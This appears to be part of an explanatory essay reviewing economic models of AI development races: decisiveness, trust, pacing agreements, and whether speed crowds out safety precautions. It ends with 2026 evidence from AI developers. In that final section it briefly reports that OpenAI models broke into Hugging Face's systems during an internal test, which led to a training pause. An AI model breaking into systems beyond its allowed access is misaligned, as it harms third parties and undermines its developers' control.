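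The percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts, because μ has no obvious measurable counterpart. The model also assumes, rather than shows, that a safer team is slower.

### When luck helps decide the winner

A research team that is slightly behind may still finish first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added this element of chance to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. It kept the rest of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's set-up but used Hirshleifer's gap rule, with scores in place of efforts. The rule's constant, m, represents the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win,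 as in the original model.

The effect of decisiveness (m) is easiest to see when two states are equally capable and know it. If one state lowers its safety (s) by ε, its chance of winning rises by about εm/4. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, where e is enmity. The extra danger lowers the state's expected payoff by ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway. Each state therefore chooses a safety level of 2/(me), or 1 if that is lower. At an enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent when m is 10, 56 per cent when m is 5, and zero when m is below about 2.2.

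Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that when states do not know each other's capabilities, greater decisiveness always raises the risk, unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they proved only that the risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one that is almost pure luck. In their simulations, the risk rose sharply with decisiveness, then fell slightly once the decisiveness parameter m exceeded 20.

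Luck also affects whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. In a simulated race with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, it was more dangerous only when m was above about 6. In a less decisive race, close rivals gain less from cutting safety, so knowing that they are close does less harm. A state that is far behind can still learn from public knowledge that cutting corners would be pointless.

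Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States quickly built its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. This is good evidence that a mistaken fear of being behind can speed up a race, but missile counts do not measure how much safety the United States gave up.

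They also considered races in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. If both states' safety counts equally, neither knows its own capability, and enmity is 0.9, each chooses a level of safety 45 per cent lower than it would if only the winner's safety counted, provided that neither level is at the ceiling.

### When every rival's technology is dangerous

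*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a competition in which each player deploys its own version of a technology and chooses how loosely to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. If no player reaches that point, the players compete in a Tullock contest in which the strength of each player's technology takes the place of effort.

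The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions that anyone has chosen. A player with tighter restrictions could loosen them to that level and improve its odds of winning without adding any danger. So in any equilibrium where players do not choose at random, they all choose the same restrictions, even if some care much less about winning than others. The player that values winning most determines how tight the restrictions can be, because it is the most tempted to loosen them.

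In Polborn's numerical example, each player loses 1 in a catastrophe, the winner gains only 0.1, and the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. With two players, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent if decisiveness, r, is 3, and 42 per cent if r is 30. With five players, the chances are 4.5 and 32 per cent, because one player's small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many.

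At a 42 per cent risk, each of the two players expects to lose about 0.39, whereas each would expect to gain about 0.05 if both kept the risk close to zero. Rivals in an ordinary contest can avoid expected losses by staying out, but staying out does not protect them from a shared catastrophe. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) likewise find that firms in a large enough market race even though success has negative expected value. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match human intelligence on problems of every kind.

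Polborn's figures are for the safest equilibrium. Having no restrictions is also always an equilibrium, because a player that adopted restrictions alone would reduce its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

### Which teams enter

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, asked which teams would join a race for AGI in the first place. Their teams choose how much to spend on research, as in Tullock's contest. With two teams and a prize of 1, team i succeeds with probability

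aᵢxᵢ/(bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ)

where x is a team's research effort, a is the best chance of success it could ever have and b measures how hard it finds the research. Since a can be less than 1 and b more than 0, it is possible that nobody succeeds.

Naudé and Dimitri assumed each team wants the best possible chance of winning and will spend as much as it can without expecting a loss. If c is now the cost of a unit of effort, only the team with the highest value of a/c − b takes part. Suppose c is 1 and b is 0.1 for both teams, while a is 0.8 for the stronger team and 0.6 for the weaker. The stronger team spends 0.7, wins 70 per cent of the time and breaks even on average. The weaker team stays out because it would lose money at any level of spending.

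Naudé and Dimitri inferred that few teams would compete for AGI, and found this reassuring. But the result depends on teams caring only about winning. If the stronger team maximised its profit instead, it would spend 0.15, and the weaker team would enter and spend 0.35. The weaker team would then win 35 per cent of the time and the stronger one 20 per cent. If both maximised profit, both would enter, as unequal rivals usually do in a raffle.

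Naudé and Dimitri proposed taxing the winner more heavily the less friendly its AGI is to humanity. In the example, a tax above 87.5 per cent would keep even the stronger team out. But teams in this model do not choose how safe their AI will be, so the tax can only reduce research. They also suggested that governments buy or reward partial results. This second prize would make teams invest more. Naudé and Dimitri expected the extra investment to improve the quality of the research, but it would also make AGI more likely. In Loury's race, by contrast, a reward for the loser slows firms down, because a firm can collect it without doing more research.

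### How a lead changes the incentive to wait

A state that is behind may have a chance to catch up before it has to gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over many periods, in which two states move through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a less capable version that it understands better and can run more safely. At the third level the technology is perfectly safe and certain to work. A disaster costs each state 1, and losing the race costs e, which is less than 1.

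Suppose two states are tied at the second level and would otherwise both wait. Each expects the other to win half the time, for an average loss of e/2. If one state deploys a version with probability q of ending the race, whether in victory or disaster, it avoids that expected loss with probability q. It will therefore deploy if qe/2 is greater than the chance of disaster. If q is 0.5 and e is 0.6, it will accept a risk of disaster of up to 15 per cent.

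A state one level behind will accept a higher risk, up to 22.5 per cent with the same numbers, because it loses about three times in four if both states wait and progress is slow. It also knows less about the technology, so it runs a greater risk than a better-informed state to get the same performance. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally capable version more safely.

A race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a tie. Stafford and colleagues found that this happens when enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a good chance of working. The leader may then hurry too, partly to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak, the laggard waits, and the danger grows as the laggard catches up. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, by contrast, a larger lead never makes the winner less safe when teams know each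 other's capabilities, because a team too far behind cannot win by taking more risk.

Improving the safety of a technology can also raise the overall risk of disaster. In one example, enmity between two states is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If deploying the most capable version carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster, both states deploy it immediately. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can wait. Above 20 per cent, the leader can wait as well, and if the states become tied, they deploy only a safer, less capable version. An improvement that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states would deploy the most capable version immediately. Further improvements would reduce the overall risk, because both states would already be deploying immediately.

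### If rivals can watch and respond

In most of these models, each rival chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, objected that a rival in such models cannot hold back on condition that others do the same, then resume racing if they cheat. *Safety Not Guaranteed* answers only part of this objection. Its states see each other's progress, but Stafford and colleagues considered only strategies that depend on current levels of knowledge, so no state can punish another for what it did earlier.

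The objection is especially awkward for Armstrong and colleagues because they suggested that teams might reach the equilibrium through a ratchet, in which each team lowers its safety a little, then a little more as the others do the same. Teams that can respond to each other in this way could also agree to stop, and threaten to resume if anyone broke the agreement. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that agreements might let teams avoid the equilibrium, but did not model them.

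Rivals who can observe each other's precautions can still face a high risk of catastrophe. Polborn notes that if players move in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, they will reach the safest equilibrium. In the example with a decisiveness of 30, that equilibrium still has a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe. To do better, players need some way to penalize cheating. The one-shot models are therefore most convincing where precautions are hard to observe and the winner's lead is permanent, because rivals would discover cheating too late to respond.

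Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that even without an agreement, firms may delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experience, although the advantage of moving first can still make them deploy too early. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that competition could lead companies to underinvest in safety, but treat this as a collective action problem that they may be able to solve.

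Stafford and Trager modelled a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to race. They compare it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. Giving the laggard money instead would be less reliable, because a laggard paid all at once could keep racing, and a leader paying in instalments could stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain. Such a deal can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the rewards for winning are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

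## The case that a shared disaster gives rivals a reason to stop

When one firm drops out of a patent race, the other can go on to take the prize at its own pace. But if a disaster would end every firm's profits, the last firm still advancing may prefer to stop too, because it is the only remaining source of danger and has its own profits to lose. The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model choose only once, so they cannot respond when a rival stops, but firms that watch each other might.

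*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, begins with remarks that Hassabis and Amodei made in January 2026. The remarks came from two different panels, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Amodei was agreeing with Hassabis's suggestion that a slightly slower pace might be good, not with his support for a joint pause.

Transformer called the executives' situation a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does. In a coordination game, each side would stop if it were sure the other would. The executives' remarks fit either game, because players in both prefer a joint stop to a joint race. To tell the games apart, someone would have to ask the executives whether they would continue if every competitor had already stopped.

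### When going on no longer pays

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same fixed speed, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's yearly profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate of disaster rises or stays the same as the frontier (the more advanced of the two technologies) moves forward. It drops to zero once both firms have stopped, because only advancing is dangerous.

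Suppose a firm's rival has just stopped. Going on would raise the firm's profit by 30 per cent a year, and the hazard is 20 per cent a year. In the next month its profit would rise by about 2.5 per cent, and it would run a risk of about 1.7 per cent of losing that profit forever. It should go on. The firm should stop when

proportional growth in profit from going on = hazard rate

The discount rate drops out, because the extra profit and the possible loss would both last forever.

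This rule treats the rival's technology as fixed. While both firms are racing, that is too optimistic, because the rival's progress will reduce the firm's profit. Yet Fudenberg and Koh proved that the rule gives an upper limit on how far the frontier can go, provided each firm sees immediately when the other stops. At that limit, a firm whose rival had stopped would stop too. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the other will follow, and both are better off stopping together than going further. The same reasoning works with more than two firms.

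The lower limit is the point at which a monopolist would stop, because the last firm still in the race has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. This assumes that a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress. The firms stop at the same time only at the upper limit, because before that point a firm that saw its rival stop would gain by going a little further.

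In one of the paper's examples, firms share a market according to Hirshleifer's gap rule, with technology in place of effort. When the firms are level, continuing alone raises a firm's profit by 80 per cent a year. 30 percentage points of this come from a more valuable product and 50 from customers taken from the rival. If the hazard starts at 20 per cent a year and grows by about half each year, the lower limit comes after 1.9 years and the upper limit after 3.5. In an equilibrium where one firm is expected to stop first, both continue until the upper limit.

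By then the chance that a disaster has already happened is 78 per cent. Two firms that could commit to stopping together would ignore the 50 points, because neither can take customers from the other if they stay level. They would stop after one year, at a cumulative risk of 22 per cent. The rest of the risk comes from business stealing. Even in stopping at 22 per cent, the firms would be counting only their own losses, not harm to anyone outside the industry.

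A more dangerous technology makes these firms more careful. If the hazard started at 40 per cent a year instead of 20, the upper limit would come after 1.7 years, and the cumulative risk by then would be 63 per cent.

### When firms learn of a stop late

A firm that stops without its rival knowing is worse off for a time. The rival keeps advancing, which lowers the firm's profit and prolongs the danger. Fudenberg and Koh model this by having news of a stop arrive after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. Each firm continues because the other does, and a disaster is certain to happen eventually.

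The example starts at a point where the danger is already extreme, and racing leads to disaster after one year on average. A firm that continues alone raises its profit by only 50 per cent a year, and a rival's progress lowers it by 25 per cent a year. The discount rate is 10 per cent. Under these assumptions, a joint stop is worth ten years of current profit to each firm, while racing forever is worth 1.2 years.

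With so much to gain, even a small chance that the news will arrive in time justifies stopping first. Racing forever is sustainable only if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. That limit is shorter for less patient firms, and at a discount rate of 30 per cent it is five years. So in this example, late detection alone is a weak explanation for a race that ends in disaster.

Quicker news creates a smaller problem. Each firm may hold out for the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second ends up with the better technology. That advantage is small when news travels fast, and every month of holding out is dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh showed that, once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot of the upper limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

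### When a rival might never stop

The result changes much more if each firm suspects that the other will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival a "crazy type", but a sane firm that thought the disaster impossible would behave the same way. In their model, trust is the probability each firm assigns to its rival being a type that would stop.

Firms can stop one at a time or together, and faster news of a rival's stop affects the two cases differently. If one firm stops first, hoping the other will follow, faster news helps because the other learns of the stop sooner. If both plan to stop on the same day, each is tempted to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. Faster news reduces the downside of waiting, so the plan is more likely to fail.

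The table applies their formulas to the example above.

| Average delay before a stop is known | Trust below which both firms always race to ruin | Trust above which a certain race to ruin is no longer an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 11% | 11% |
| 6 months | 8% | 8% |
| None | 5% | 5% |

Where the two columns differ, levels of trust between them allow both an immediate joint stop and a race to ruin. If trust is a little over 8 per cent, the firms could stop together if news took four years to arrive, but would always race if it took one or two. At six months, a certain race to ruin is no longer an equilibrium, but some risk remains. If the odds that a rival would stop are twice the threshold odds, two willing firms can still have up to a one in four chance of racing forever.

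The trust required is low only because the example assumes such a high hazard. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, firms would need a trust of about 13 per cent even with instant news. Firms that see less danger in continuing need more trust in each other before they will stop.

### Pacing instead of stopping

A permanent stop that ends all danger is a poor description of AI development. A laboratory can resume work, and a system already in use may remain dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh note that if the hazard stays at whatever level the firms have reached, stopping only prevents it from growing further. A firm then stops when its proportional profit growth falls to

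(yearly increase in the hazard)/(ρ + hazard)

Suppose the discount rate, ρ, is 10 per cent and the hazard rises by 10 percentage points a year. If the hazard is now 10 per cent, the threshold is 50 per cent, so a firm whose profit would grow by 30 per cent a year stops. If the hazard is now 40 per cent, the threshold falls to 20 per cent and the same firm goes on, because it has less expected future profit to protect.

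By the autumn of 2026, the industry's discussion had also shifted from pausing AI development to controlling its pace. In July, staff at rival AI companies called on Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development, though they did not ask any company to slow down at that point (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

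Firms in this second model can change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is a hazard only when the frontier is ahead of safety research. Firms can therefore avoid all risk by advancing only as fast as safety research does, which the paper calls pacing.

Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 per cent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by 30 per cent. Safety advances at half that speed, and the hazard is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 per cent a year. If both pace themselves to match safety, profits grow by 10 per cent, so pacing lowers each firm's growth by 10 points. At a hazard below 10 per cent a year, both firms prefer the race, and lasting cooperation is impossible.

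If a firm is ahead of a rival that always races, slowing to half speed means giving up 25 points of growth. When the hazard is above 25 per cent, the firm would still gain by slowing for a time, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium strategy. Between 10 and 25 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety advances at 80 per cent of the firms' top speed, they fall to 4 and 10 per cent. But firms that are already far ahead of safety research may keep racing, because they would give up too much growth waiting for it to catch up.

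In the middle range, the firms can sustain the slower pace by threatening to race. Each keeps to the slower pace as long as both always have, and races forever once either speeds up. The threat is less effective when firms develop their systems internally before releasing them, because rivals see only deployed systems. Fudenberg and Koh assume that new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag, and only then earn profits and create danger. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead throughout the lag, and keeps it even if its rival then races too.

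With the numbers above and a discount rate of 30 per cent, pacing remains sustainable with a lag of up to eight months when the hazard is 12 per cent a year, up to 22 months at 15 per cent, and more than four and a half years at 20 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the laboratories, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress.

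Pacing is still not certain. With a lag of any length, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to race from a level start. A firm that slowed down alone would fall behind without reducing the danger, because its rival's technology would still set the frontier.

### Tan's suicide region

David Tan starts from the same shared disaster and reaches the opposite conclusion. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper he first posted in December 2025, models two rivals that can each deploy AGI at a cost I. It works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each of them D. If the first to deploy takes the whole prize, V, its expected payoff is

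sV − (1 − s)D − I

and the other's is

−(1 − s)D

The disaster term is the same whether a rival leads or follows, so it cancels when the rival compares the two. Leading is better whenever sV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

Suppose V is 100, I is 9, D is 1,000 and AGI works 90 per cent of the time. The first to deploy expects to lose 19 and the other expects to lose 100, so each hurries to be first. Deployment has a positive expected value only if V is above 121, but the rivals deploy at any V above 10. Tan calls this range the suicide region. Raising D to 10,000 would move the top of the region to 1,121 but leave the bottom at 10, so in this model a worse disaster does not make anyone wait.

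A shared disaster can even make rivals hurry. A rival that believes its own system would work 90 per cent of the time, but the other's only 80 per cent, expects to lose 100 if it deploys first and 200 if the other does. The worse it thinks a disaster would be, the more it wants to deploy first. Tan concludes that a limited accident would not slow the race unless it led to new rules, such as liability for unsafe deployment or a duty to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48 per cent of the prize for the rivals to delay deployment until the time that is best for them jointly.

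Tan's comparison leaves out the case in which neither rival deploys. Both then get zero, which is better than losing 19. If each were sure that the other would wait, neither would deploy anywhere in the suicide region, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan's payoffs therefore describe a coordination game in that region. He reaches the pessimistic result because he assumes the race is already under way, so a player who waits will see its rival deploy.

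The two groups differ on this assumption. Fudenberg and Koh are hopeful because a firm that stops can cause its rival to stop. In Tan's model, rivals cannot influence each other in this way, so a firm that waits gives up the prize and still faces the disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits a long period of development in which firms can watch each other and a short lead is worth little, while Tan's fits the last days of a race in which a single deployment would decide the outcome.

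Tan partly accepts this distinction. He expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while neither side is close to AGI, because each can see that it has time. Near the end, monitoring could intensify it, because a side that saw it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system at once.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

Whether the AI race is a coordination game depends on how dangerous it is to go on alone. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an exact condition for two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than a half. The race is a prisoner's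 dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if c is larger.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 24. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is 40, neither wants to be the only one to accelerate. But a country whose rival is already accelerating will accelerate too at any value of c, because it bears c either way. The disaster then doesn't affect its choice, as in Tan's model.

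*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers how likely a disaster must be to make building AI alone a bad bet. If winning is worth W, a disaster is a loss of D, and neither side gains or loses when neither builds, the threshold is a probability of W/(W + D). That is 50 per cent if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if nine times as bad and 1 per cent if 99 times as bad. A reader objected that leaders who hoped that AI would save them from ageing and death might value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

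The post answers Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work because a side that holds back cannot retaliate once the other's AI succeeds. The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, so fear of losing cannot turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. It does affect how confident each side must be that the other will pause. Suppose winning is worth 1, a disaster costs 9 and its probability is 20 per cent. If losing costs 1, a side should pause when it thinks the other is at least 44 per cent likely to pause. If losing costs 5, the figure rises to 71 per cent.

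Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also describe the race between states as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that states race because they believe superintelligence would bring decisive military power, and that this same belief makes racing extremely dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the LessWrong post quotes, shares the belief but expects any agreement to be unstable because a sprint to superintelligence would be so easy and tempting. If the sprint carries a high enough risk of disaster, the temptation disappears, but each side still has to fear that the other sees less risk.

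The race is therefore a coordination problem if every serious competitor thinks that going on alone is too dangerous, but not if even one disagrees. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a laboratory that puts the risk at 20 per cent would pause if its rival did, but one that puts it at 2 per cent would build anyway. No promise from the first laboratory would change the second's choice, though a penalty or better evidence about the risk might.

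## Whether racing for speed crowds out precaution

The classic models show that rivals put too much effort into winning, but this doesn't show that they take too little care. In Loury's model, firms choose only how much to spend on research, so they have no precautions to give up. A drug firm that switches to a crash programme might skip a six-month toxicity study, or it might have some of its extra staff run the study while the others keep searching. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts carelessness, but it assumes that a safer team is slower. That depends on whether taking care uses up something the team needs to win.

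### What care costs a rival

Precaution slows a competitor down when it needs the same time, staff or computers as the race. For example, an AI laboratory cannot train its next model on chips that it is using to test the last one. A closer race makes those chips more valuable for training, so racing directly crowds out precaution.

Some precautions cost a firm money but no time, because it can pay outsiders to do the work while its own research continues. Suppose the prize is $100 million, and a $4 million test would lower the chance that a defect wipes out the prize from 10 to 4 per cent. A firm that was sure to win would buy the test, which is worth $6 million to it. With one equal rival, the firm has only a 50 per cent chance of winning, so the test is worth $3 million if the firm must pay before it knows who will win, and it won't buy it. If it can pay after winning, the test is worth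 $6 million again and the firm will buy it.

Rivalry can therefore reduce this kind of care too, but not because firms hurry. If both firms run crash programmes, each has the same even chance of winning as if both ran ordinary ones, so the test is worth the same. The crash programmes matter only if a firm has put its whole budget into the race and can't borrow more.

Care can also help a firm win. A drug firm that skips a trial the regulator requires can't bring its drug to market. Customers may also prefer the safer product, in which case competition makes firms more careful. But care helps a firm win only if customers or regulators can observe it. A company that buys an AI service also has much less reason to pay extra for a lower risk to strangers than for a service that won't leak its data.

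### A contest between speed and care

A variation on Tullock's raffle shows how strong crowding out can be when care takes time. Each of n rivals splits one unit of resources between speed, s, and care, 1 − s. A rival's chance of winning is its own speed divided by everyone's combined speed. The probability of disaster equals the winner's s. The winner gains V if there is no disaster, and all n rivals lose L if there is one.

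Suppose all the rivals have chosen the same s, and one of them considers raising its speed by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning would rise by ε(n − 1)/(n²s). Winning is worth (1 − s)V more than losing, because the danger of losing L is the same whichever rival wins. The extra speed therefore brings in

ε(n − 1)(1 − s)V/(n²s)

But with probability 1/n this rival would have won anyway, and its victory is now more dangerous by ε. A disaster would cost it both the prize and L, so the expected cost is ε(V + L)/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

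(n − 1)(1 − s)V = ns(V + L)

which gives

s = (n − 1)V/((2n − 1)V + nL)

Since every rival chooses the same speed, s is also the chance of disaster. With two rivals and V and L both equal to 1, that chance is 20 per cent. The table shows the chance of disaster, in per cent, when V is 1.

| | Two rivals | Three rivals | Five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 33 | 40 | 44 |
| L = 1 | 20 | 25 | 29 |
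| L = 10 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 6.8 |

When there are more rivals, each one is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being dangerous. The gain from extra speed also falls, but by less. The rivals would do best as a group by putting almost all their resources into care, because one of them will win however slowly they all go.

When L is zero, the risk in this model does not depend on the size of the prize. With two rivals, the risk is 33 per cent whether the prize is 1 or 1,000, because a bigger prize raises the reward for speed and the winner's possible loss in the same proportion. Shrinking the prize alone therefore does not reduce the risk.

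Sharing the prize lowers the risk of disaster. Suppose two rivals compete for a total prize of 1 and lose nothing else in a disaster. If the winner takes it all, the risk is 33 per cent. Now suppose each rival receives 0.4 if there is no disaster, and the winner receives a further 0.2. A rival can gain only the extra 0.2 by being faster, so V is 0.2. Each rival would also lose its 0.4 in a disaster, so L is 0.4. The formula gives a risk of 0.2/(0.6 + 0.8), or 14 per cent.

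### How far the example holds

The example assumes a fixed budget, which forces speed to crowd out care, so it cannot be evidence that this happens. It only shows how large the consequences are if it does. The percentages are illustrative, because speed has no natural unit. The example also gives speed no value of its own, whereas a slower race to develop a drug makes patients wait longer. The rivals choose only once, so they cannot respond to each other.

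The formula also implies that better safety techniques may not reduce the risk. Suppose a new technique halves the chance of disaster at any given speed, from s to s/2. With two rivals and V and L equal to 1, each rival uses the whole improvement to go faster, doubling its speed from 0.2 to 0.4, and the risk stays at 20 per cent. Techniques reduce the risk only if they are so good that a rival devoting no resources to care would cause a disaster less than 20 per cent of the time.

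The exact offset depends on the raffle's odds staying the same when everyone doubles their speed. Under Hirshleifer's gap rule, with speeds in place of efforts and k equal to 5, the risk also starts at 20 per cent. But halving the danger raises the risk to 50 per cent, because both rivals give up care altogether.

Customers who value care reduce the risk, though perhaps not by much. Suppose a rival's number of raffle tickets is its speed multiplied by its care, so that buyers reward both. With two rivals and V and L equal to 1, the risk falls only from 20 to 17 per cent. Buyers would have to give care much more weight to halve the risk, as they would if each rival's tickets were its speed multiplied by the fifth power of its care.

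If a regulator in this example made both rivals put 0.9 of their resources into care, the risk would be 10 per cent and each rival would still have an even chance of winning. Each rival's expected payoff would rise from 0.20 to 0.35, so both should welcome a binding rule, even though neither would follow it alone.

### Risky research is a different matter

In the 1980s, economists also asked whether races make firms take too many risks, but their answers are easy to misread as answers about safety. In their papers, a project is risky if the firm can't predict when it will finish or how well it will turn out. A failed project wastes the firm's own money but harms nobody else.

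Dasgupta and Stiglitz concluded in their paper on the speed of research that a market may do research too fast while taking too little risk over when projects finish. In *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, de Meza and Klette (1986) contradicted them. They found that if a project is as likely to finish early by a given amount of time as late by the same amount, the market never chooses safer projects than is best for society, and may choose riskier ones.

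*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) uses an example to show why firms might gamble too much. Two firms are each developing a product whose value is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 5. The better product earns its full value and the other earns nothing. Firm A could instead choose a project worth anything from 3 to 6, which has the same average.

If A takes the gamble, B's chance of winning with a product worth 5 falls from certainty to two in three, and its chance with a product worth 4 rises from zero to one in three. The two changes are the same size, but B loses more from the first because that product is worth more. If the values are in millions of dollars, the gamble raises A's expected earnings by about $278,000 and lowers B's by about $56,000. Society gains the difference, about $222,000, because it uses only the better product. If the gamble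 cost A an extra $250,000, A would still take it, and society would lose.

This result depends on good outcomes being common enough. If B's product were usually worth 4 and only rarely 5, A's gamble would help B on average. Society would gain more from the gamble than A did, so A would gamble too little. Dasgupta and Maskin's proof that firms take excessive risks therefore assumes that the likelihood of a result does not fall too fast as results get better. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, likewise found that the gap between private and social choices depends on how lopsided the distribution of discovery dates is and how much the competitors dislike risk. So economists have no general answer even to their own version of the question.

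Dasgupta and Maskin were firmer about speed. They concluded that firms choose faster and more expensive projects than is best for society, even when the winner receives the full social value of its invention.

They also concluded, more tentatively, that rivals choose projects that are too similar. Suppose two firms use the same method, which has a 40 per cent chance of working, and share the prize if it does. Each expects 20 per cent of the prize. One of them could switch to an unrelated method with a 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one firm succeeds would rise from 40 to 52 per cent, but the firm that switched would expect only 16 per cent of the prize, so neither switches. Most of the benefit would go to the rival, which would more often win alone.

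If unusual methods were as cheap and as likely to work as popular ones, firms would choose them without encouragement. More competition may also lead firms to try them. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) finds that stronger competition increases the variety of projects that firms develop, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication.

None of these findings shows whether racing makes firms careless. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, a wide spread of possible results is useful because society can ignore the bad ones, but it can't ignore a product that injures people. Risk in their sense, meaning that spread, is also different from danger. A long shot at a new kind of battery is risky by this definition, though it may be harmless. A larger version of a proven AI model counts as safe because it is almost certain to work, even if it may endanger a great many people.

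### Evidence from AI developers

In the second half of 2026, there were several signs that precaution slows the leading American developers down. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models for deployment. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, the company used the time to tighten and test its research environments, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

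Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November, though no incident had prompted it. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects from the teams that make its models more capable. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, explains that it will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

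These precautions take staff and weeks that a lab could otherwise spend racing. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reposted on LessWrong by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Computing power is scarce too. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI had so little to spare in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. At such times, chips that run safety tests could be earning money instead.

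Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui. This suggests that pausing alone would put a firm at a disadvantage, since a firm that lost nothing by pausing could do so without its rivals. The evidence is weak, though, because a firm that fears a shared disaster would want its rivals to pause too, even if its own pause did it no harm.

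The argument that care helps a company win comes mainly from Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented people and other companies then copy those practices. When a candidate accepts a job because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers.

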